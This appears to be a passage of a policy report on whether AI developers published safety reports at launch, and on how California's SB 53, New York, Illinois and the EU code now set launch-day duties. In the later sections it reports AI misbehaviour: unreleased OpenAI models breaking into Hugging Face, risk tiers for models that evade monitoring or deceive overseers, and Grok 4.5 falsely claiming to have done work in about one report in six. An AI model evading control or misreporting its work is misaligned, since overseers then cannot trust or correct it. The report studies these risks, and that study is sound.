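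Google's statements to the two magazines did not address the lawmakers' definition of deployment or their request for a timetable. Google later acted more in line with that definition, as the Gemini 3 Pro card was available on the day of the preview release.

### The charge as an argument

The accusation that a company broke its word by launching without a card has four premises:

1. The company made the promise.
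2. The promise covered this model.
3. The promise required publication by launch day.
4. The company had published no report by launch day.

The first, second and fourth differ from case to case, while the third raises the same difficulty in all of them.

| Premise | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company made the promise | Yes, in all three documents, though less formally for the G7 code | Same as Google | Only at Seoul |
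| The promise covered the model | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| It required publication by launch | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| Nothing was out at launch | True for 22 days | True, and no card ever followed | True for 42 days |

The best evidence for the third premise is in the White House text. The companies tied their reports to "public releases", gave users' needs as the reason, and promised the results of tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". A developer should have those results before it deploys the model. A user who gets the report weeks after release has spent those weeks without the information the promise was meant to provide.

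But the text set no deadline for publication. The Seoul companies accepted one for their safety frameworks, so they were evidently able to commit to a deadline. The signatories also had not treated launch day as binding. OpenAI took nearly three months to publish the GPT-4o card in 2024, and Google took about four months that year to publish dangerous-capability results for a model it had announced in February.

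People usually take a promise without a date to mean "within a reasonable time". How much delay that allows the companies depends on why the report was late and how long the model stayed in use.

### Google

Google would find it hardest to deny that the White House commitments covered its model. It had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as ahead of its competitors "by meaningful margins", and Nolan and Kahn judged that the commitments almost certainly applied, so the dispute is about whether the card came too late.

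People used the March version of the model for 42 days. Google published the first card just over halfway through that period, and the first detailed results, which TIME dates to April 28, came eight days before it ended. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said in early April that the company had already run its safety tests and would publish the results at the full launch. If so, Google could have posted its existing results within days. It missed no written deadline, but people who used the March version got almost none of the benefit that the sixth White House commitment describes.

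The lawmakers relied on the Seoul text instead. Their case is stronger on paragraph VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders, than on paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment. PauseAI's background paper argues that Google "explicitly" broke paragraph VIII and broke the "spirit" of paragraph I.

The charge under paragraph I is weak because its wording only requires companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google did not have to give the British institute early access. Google also said that it had tested the model internally. The late card matters here mainly as evidence of whether Google assessed the risks before launch, as it had promised. The order in which its documents appeared suggests that it relied on results for Gemini 2.0 when it judged the most severe risks. A report on launch day would have shown whether it did.

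Of the charges against Google, the one under paragraph VIII has the most support in the text. The company promised only to explain, and even "not at all" would have been an acceptable answer. Fortune asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google did not say until late August. Google could argue that the paragraph concerns its process in general, so that one description could cover every model, and that the text sets no deadline. But paragraph VIII, unlike paragraph VII, has no exception for commercial secrets, and Google showed in August that it could answer the question in a sentence.

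### OpenAI

OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, so it broke the promises if they covered the model. The only defense is that they didn't cover it, which is true under the White House text if "current" means the day of the launch and not July 2023.

The Seoul definition is a little wider, since a model only has to match the most advanced ones. GPT-4.1 matched OpenAI's best released models in software work but not in mathematics, and the companies did not specify whether a model must match the leaders in every area or in just one. The G7 code is no clearer, because it does not define "most advanced". Critics do not appear to have proved a breach of any of the three documents.

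OpenAI's safety framework, which promises to publish test results for "major deployments", may be a better basis for the charge. OpenAI made this promise the day after GPT-4.1 launched, but it was in force a month later when the company put the model into ChatGPT, which looks like a major deployment by any ordinary standard. The safety scores OpenAI published that day did not cover weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI could reply that "major" refers to how capable the model is, not how many people use it.

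OpenAI's delay over deep research is closer to Google's case. Five days after releasing the tool, and ahead of the Paris summit, OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it "remains committed" to the promises it had made at Bletchley and Seoul. It also listed "transparent reporting" among its safety practices, but didn't publish the system card for deep research until 18 days later. OpenAI told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" on the tool. The wait is easier to defend than Google's because the tool's release was limited.

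The three documents almost certainly don't cover the GPT-4o personality updates. The companies promised reports on new and more powerful models or on significant releases, and OpenAI presented the April 2025 update as a minor improvement.

### xAI

xAI launched Grok 4 with less documentation than Google or OpenAI had provided for their flagship models, but it had also promised less. It did not sign the White House commitments, and it was not among the companies that pledged in early 2025 to report under the G7 code. Critics who accuse it of breaking a promise therefore have to rely on Seoul.

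Grok 4 clearly meets the Seoul definition, because xAI claimed the top score on one of the hardest benchmarks of the day. But the Seoul duty to report is weaker than the White House one. It appears in the preamble as a best practice that companies affirm, with no mention of individual releases. xAI could say that it honored the practice by publishing the card in August. But the card came after an unexplained delay of 42 days, during which xAI did not answer a reporter who asked whether one existed, and that is hard to reconcile with any sensible meaning of public reporting.

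xAI's later edit of the card fits the Seoul text worse than the delay does. Once xAI had removed the name of the UK AI Security Institute, the card no longer explained the role of a government body, which is the example that paragraph VIII gives, though the institute may have asked for the change.

xAI met the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks only on paper, since the draft it published in February 2025 did not cover models already in development.

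### Studies of whether companies keep their word

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories, for a total of 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

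The companies' average total score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also did better than those that joined in September 2023.

The companies averaged 64% on the sixth commitment, public reporting. Anthropic scored 100%, Google 86%, and OpenAI and Meta 71% each. Google lost its point on adversarial testing results, and OpenAI lost points on its models' limitations and suitable uses. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues observe that market forces clearly encourage companies to publish capabilities.

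The public-reporting score is probably the fairest in the study, because companies promised to publish these reports. For most of the other commitments, they never promised to publish proof, so a company may have kept its promise privately and received no credit. However, the score does not measure punctuality. It counts whatever was public on December 31, 2024, so the GPT-4o card, which came nearly three months late, could earn as much as one published on launch day. Because of the cutoff, the study also cannot settle any of the disputes of 2025.

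Wang and colleagues blame the drafting of the commitments as well as the companies. The text includes no test for success, and the White House created no way to monitor compliance. Some companies declared themselves compliant on doubtful grounds. Meta, for instance, cited its public documents as proof that it shares information with other companies and governments, though the commitment concerns information beyond what is public. The team points to a better model, an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside what it has done about it.

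Nineteen organizations sent reports under the G7 code in the first batch, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and 24 had done so by the end of the first round. The OECD (2025) found that the reports described increasingly sophisticated methods of evaluating and reducing risk. But outside reviewers thought the answers were high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to verify, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026). That paper adds that a company could complete a report without naming a single risk it faces. The OECD released an improved form in May 2026, and more than 50 companies had pledged to use it by then, according to the OECD (2026).

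The Seoul companies set a deadline for only one of their promises, to publish a safety framework, so it is the easiest to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the 12 that had.

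Publishing a framework does not make the companies' other promises checkable either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored those 12 documents on 65 weighted criteria. The frameworks scored low, and their wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems neared danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. But in paragraph IV each company also promises not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, and that promise is harder to believe from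 a company that has removed its commitment to pause.

Mistral, which signed at Seoul but is not on METR's list, told Axios that the institute's index penalizes open models, even though customers can add their own safety controls to them. That criticism may be fair, but it does not explain why Mistral's framework is missing.

Some companies and legislators have concluded that voluntary promises are not enough. In 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, arguing that AI that speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". California's legislators had already credited the major developers, in SB 53, with making published safety frameworks an industry practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, reproduces the passage.

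## What the law now requires at launch

The voluntary promises set no deadline for publishing a report on a new model, but California's SB 53 does. Since January 1, 2026, developers of frontier models have had to publish a report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new one. European Union rules that began to apply on August 2, 2025 also require a report, but the developer sends it to a regulator and may publish only a summary. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and the April 2025 GPT-4o update all came out before either set of rules applied.

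### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law as enacted. The law covers *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the first training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

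To *deploy* a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. It does not mention price or what the developer calls the release.

The report can be very short. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this concerns safety testing. Only large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law.

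*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

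Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has been "substantially modified enough" to need a new report, so each company in effect defines which updates require one.

A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule would make a silent edit like xAI's to the Grok 4 card harder to defend, though the law requires developers to disclose only the extent of outside testing, not the testers' names.

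No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so it sets no fine for one that publishes nothing. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the law also creates no new liability for harm that a model causes. Other state laws, such as the one on false advertising, may still apply to what a company publishes.

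### What the bill lost before it passed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. SB 53 followed their report, and legislators narrowed it further in the last weeks "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's analysis lists the changes, including these:

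| Subject | Earlier version | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology |
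| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

The reporting requirement was also weakened. In July 2025 the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, promised in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that companies would have to publish their risk evaluations in redacted form, but the final law requires only summaries. The law kept the deadline, which is the part most relevant to late cards. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

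### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought the law close to California's.

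New York still differs in that its financial regulator can write rules as well as enforce them, so it may be able to specify what a report must contain without a new statute. Developers must also file disclosures with the state.

Illinois adopted most of the same framework in July 2026 with SB 315 and added the audits that California had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

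| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
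| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the New York penalty, and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois penalties. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so it may catch a missing or inaccurate report, but it will not improve a framework that requires little.

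### The European model report

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. By default, that category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other adequate means. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company carries out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market, but need not repeat earlier work that still applies.

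The company then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report describes the model, explains how the company assessed and reduced the risks and why it considers them acceptable, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The company sends the office an unredacted copy by the time the model goes on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if the office believes it is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead.

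The public gets only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information, and the code sets no date for the summary. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy group, called the public part "underwhelming" in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. His group warned that risky models could reach the market without the necessary checks, because companies don't have to publish until after deployment.

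Signing the code matters less than signing the White House commitments did, because the AI Act also binds companies that did not sign. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers are not on the list. New models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order a recall until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine under the act is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million in California.

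### Three hypothetical launches

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue operates in both California and the EU. It has signed the code, and it releases the following:

| Release | California report due by launch? | Report to the EU's AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| A small model, trained from scratch with 3 × 10^25 operations | No | Yes |
| A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, free to anyone who signs up and labeled "experimental" | Yes, almost certainly | Yes, with up to 15 business days' delay |
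| An update that makes the second model friendlier | Only if the company's own framework counts it as substantial | Only if it undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable |

**The small model** falls below California's threshold however capable it is. If the company had made it by fine-tuning a frontier model, the original training run would count and the model would be covered. The law is less clear about a small model trained on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The statute does not mention the computing used to produce training data, so a company could argue that such a model is exempt.

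Outsiders may be unable to check either way, because SB 53 does not require a developer to publish how much computing it used. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether people outside the company could verify them. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The EU's lower threshold covers this model, but a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would normally fall outside both sets of rules.

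The laws change the requirements most for experimental releases. In 2025, Google defended its delay by saying that a full report could wait until the model was finished. That defense would not work in California for a model above the threshold, and the argument that the company released the model mainly to evaluate it is weak when anyone can sign up. The result is the same under the EU rules, because a company that supplies a model free of charge as part of its business is still placing it on the market.

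The European grace period of fifteen business days, counted from March 25, 2025, would have ended on April 15, one day before Google published its first card. But the code's deadline applies to the report to the AI Office, so a company could meet it and still not publish a card for months.

The laws handle personality updates worst. The company's own framework determines whether further training requires a new report, and a new system prompt probably does not require one, because it does not change the model itself. Even if the company published a new report, the only risks SB 53 would require it to discuss are catastrophic ones. A report on the sycophantic GPT-4o could therefore have complied with the law without mentioning flattery.

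The European code is slightly better suited to such a case. It has companies run lighter tests throughout a model's life, and it treats "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities" as a possible reason to reassess their frameworks. If a company makes a change that undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable, it must update its Model Report before releasing the change. The code also names "harmful manipulation" as a risk, but that description poorly fits a model that flatters users by accident.

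### Too weak or too burdensome?

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers the fullest defense of the approach. They argue that because AI changes so quickly, early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 deals with this by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and public bodies check the claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and want California to strengthen independent evaluation, get more information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

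The writers are well informed but not detached. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. Another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. Their description also fits the 2025 bill better than the law that passed. Without audits, California has limited ways to check a company's account of its own tests.

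John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, takes a similar view of disclosure. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Critics who find SB 53 too weak point to how little it prescribes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored it against ten principles of AI governance and found only "partial or vague alignment", but a law that mainly requires disclosure was bound to do badly on such a broad test. The committee's own analysis makes the more telling point that the bill sets no standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company can comply without saying how many attempts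 it made, how hard it tried to draw out dangerous abilities, or whether it tested the version it released.

The law also has a gap for models that have not launched. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, explains that California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by two unreleased OpenAI models. No report was due because OpenAI had not deployed the models, and a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

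European critics, including the nonprofit The Future Society, objected that the code lets companies decide for themselves which systemic risks their models pose and how much risk is unacceptable.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". But Mistral, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Google, called the rules manageable and said it would sign. SB 53 requires even less of smaller developers, whose reports don't have to include any safety results.

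The choice of threshold is a more serious problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition puts unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. But raising a computing threshold to spare them would also exempt any dangerous models below it.

Anthropic raised a different objection in July 2025, saying that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. This is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but it doesn't justify letting companies keep their results private. Anthropic's own proposal at the time would have required system cards.

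Companies also object to following a different law in every state, but this objection is weaker for launch reports than for AI regulation in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, so one good system card could probably serve in all three states.

### Changes under way in California and Washington

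California has not amended SB 53's launch requirements, but it may soon. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had also recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

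In November his administration proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposal would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that companies set their own tests, but it would also be open to Anthropic's objection about rules that quickly go out of date.

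On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the proposals and that he would issue another executive order the following week to help agencies prepare. The decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "independent verification" and "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

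The federal government could still override the states. SB 53's own terms make it yield to federal law, and to a developer's federal contracts where the two strictly conflict. In summer 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to win in court. xAI's free-speech suit over a separate California law could also weaken the states' power to require reports.

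Federal legislation might extend the duty to publish. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes a bill in Congress called the FRONTIER Act that would require developers of every size to publish a report on each new frontier model. The largest would also have to satisfy a licensed outside body that their safety practices were adequate. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to remain after the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

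## The first alleged breaches of California's law

Under SB 53, the largest AI developers write their own safety frameworks and must follow them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit and self-described AI industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of failing to follow its framework, in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex and in September over GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. xAI's Grok 4.5, released in July, raises the simpler question of whether a system card was published on time. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, but the suit centers on a hacking incident rather than a system card.

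### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on February 5, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It published the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) the same day. The launch was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, so it turned on the matching safeguards, which are meant to obstruct people who want to use the model for cyberattacks.

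Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that when cyber risk is high, OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against the model deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, and therefore the law, even though its card was on time.

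OpenAI answered that the framework did not require the extra protections, which it read as applying only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the card. It also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

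Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 makes that easy, because a company may change its framework if it publishes its reasons. OpenAI said its statement explained what the rule had always meant. If Calvin is right, the statement changed the rule, and OpenAI should have published it as a change.

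OpenAI's claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy is also open to question. The company has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks of completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also advertised in the card's introduction that GPT-5.3-Codex could "take on long-running tasks", which is close to long-range autonomy, though not quite the same, since a user can steer the model while it works.

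OpenAI also treated uncertainty about hacking more cautiously than uncertainty about autonomy. It could not rule out that the model was over the hacking threshold, so it assumed that it was. It had only substitute tests for autonomy, yet it assumed that the model was under that threshold. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, its own reading of the rule would have required the missing protections. The autonomy results may have been further from the threshold, but OpenAI would need to show how far.

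Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any finding on GPT-5.3-Codex since.

### The missing risk tiers of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the one that SB 53 requires. The document also serves as the company's public summary for the European code of practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, including where the company goes beyond legal requirements. The rule at issue in February is therefore in a document that OpenAI no longer designates as its framework under California law.

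The new framework names four risks, which are cyber offense, chemical to nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For three of them it describes three tiers of increasing danger. It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers that field too new and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The tiers for loss of control, in shortened form, are these:

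| Tier | Ability | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans | Deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex projects | Can reliably escape detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

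OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. All three had long, detailed cards, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none gives a tier for any of the four risks or has a section that corresponds to them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year. Johnston told Fortune that it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that a company then has to follow through.

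OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its work on severe risks and that the newer document explains how that work fits particular regulations. The cards report results under the Preparedness Framework, including the highest rating, Critical, for Astra's cyber abilities.

This defense is fair for some risks, because a reader can translate one scale into the other. Tier 2 for weapons, for instance, is nearly identical to the High threshold for biology. Someone who knows that Astra is Critical for cyberattacks can guess that it belongs in Tier 3.

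The Midas Project noted that the translation fails for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. The closest thing it tracks is AI that speeds up AI research, which is only one of the routes to loss of control in the newer framework. The newer framework also lists deception and misalignment with human intentions. A tier would have been especially informative for Astra because it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Tiers 1 and 2 differ partly in whether a model can reliably escape monitoring.

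The wording of the new framework gives OpenAI a better defense than the one it gave Fortune. The company promised to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it called the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except for those related to AI self-improvement. It promised to record the results of its assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report under California's law. It also promised to publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere at launch, but did not explicitly promise to include a tier in a system card.

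Other passages have no such hedge. In describing how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". If OpenAI did this for the three launches, it had a result for each risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their results. If it did not, it skipped a step in its own procedure and would have to explain why assigning a tier was impracticable even for cyberattacks, on which it had already rated Astra under the other framework. That explanation would be most plausible for loss of control, where the tiers are new and hard to measure. But readers also most needed an answer on that risk, because agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

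Three weeks before the accusation, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a stronger SB 53. That request is harder to take at face value because OpenAI left its own tiers blank. Fortune could not establish why OpenAI left them blank, and no regulator has publicly ruled on the matter.

### Grok 4.5 and a card dated six days late

xAI, which now also does business as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8 and dated its card July 14. Six days is a great improvement on the 42 that Grok 4 went without a card, but SB 53 now sets the deadline at launch.

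By the date of the card, developers could call Grok 4.5 through xAI's API, and the coding program Cursor offered it to users on every plan. xAI had not yet added it to its consumer apps or to X, but the law's definition of deployment does not require that.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives neither the launch date nor a reason for the gap, so someone who opened it in August could reasonably assume that the model came out on July 14. SB 53 requires the release date, though xAI may have given it on another page.

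It is not quite certain that the card was late. xAI once edited the Grok 4 card without changing its date, so the date on an xAI card is imperfect evidence of when the file appeared. The company might also have posted the legally required items separately on launch day. In addition, SB 53 applies only above a computing threshold, and xAI does not disclose in the card how much computing it used. A regulator could settle all three points from the company's records.

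The first version of the card is 22 pages long. xAI states in the introduction that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail Grok 4.5's capabilities, both strengths and limitations, so that readers know where the model is most useful. About ten pages compare it with rivals on coding, office work, AI research and search, and about eight concern safety. Companies commonly include benchmarks in their cards, but few say that a card's main purpose is to describe capabilities.

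According to xAI's safety pages, Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the human experts' average. xAI nevertheless described the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. With its safeguards on, the model refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry ones. It therefore answered about one in 30 of the chemistry requests, which would meet the one-in-20 limit in xAI's August 2025 framework if that limit still applies and the test is comparable. Outside firms ran several of the coding and office benchmarks, but xAI credits none of them with a safety test.

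On misbehavior, the card has a section on "behaviors" with three tests:

- **Bias.** The model favored one side of a contentious question, or gave an opinion where it should have stayed neutral, 20.4% of the time.
- **Dishonesty under pressure.** It lied in 0.67% of cases on a version of MASK, the test on which Grok 4 had scored 43%. This version does not count answers in which the model is obviously playing a role, so much of the drop may come from the grading.
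- **Sycophancy.** Its accuracy fell by 0.01% when the user suggested a wrong answer.

xAI introduces these as tests of tendencies that affect, among other things, "controllability", yet none of them examines whether the model evades its overseers, disables monitoring or goes beyond its instructions. SB 53 counts a model that escapes its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and the card has no result on it. xAI also writes that it treats the dishonesty score as an indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". In the 2025 framework, a score of 50% or more would have blocked a release. Grok 4.5 would have passed easily, so nothing depended on the change this time, but xAI has apparently either dropped its rule or stopped describing it as one.

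The most telling result on misbehavior comes from FalseClaimBench, an internal test in the coding chapter that checks whether the model claims to have done work it never did, such as a fix. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 65% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 59%. xAI lists this as a strength, and it is one relative to these rivals. It also means that roughly one report in six was not fully true, which matters to a business that lets the model change its software unsupervised.

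xAI revised the card on July 20 and marked the date on the cover. The revised version grew to 28 pages, mostly because xAI added benchmarks, including a new chapter on electrical engineering and computer-aided design. It has no list of changes. Setting the two versions side by side turns up these:

| Item | July 14 version | July 20 version |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, a test of exploiting software flaws | Grok 4.5 first with 80.4%; Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because it refused | Grok 4.5 third, behind Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol; Opus 4.8 at 78.1% |
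| DeepSearchQA, a test of research on the web | 85.3% for Grok 4.5 | 38.4% for Grok 4.5 |
| FalseClaimBench | Includes GPT-5.5 | Omits GPT-5.5 |
| Multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Run with the model's safeguards on | Run without any safeguards, as a general rule for the chapter |
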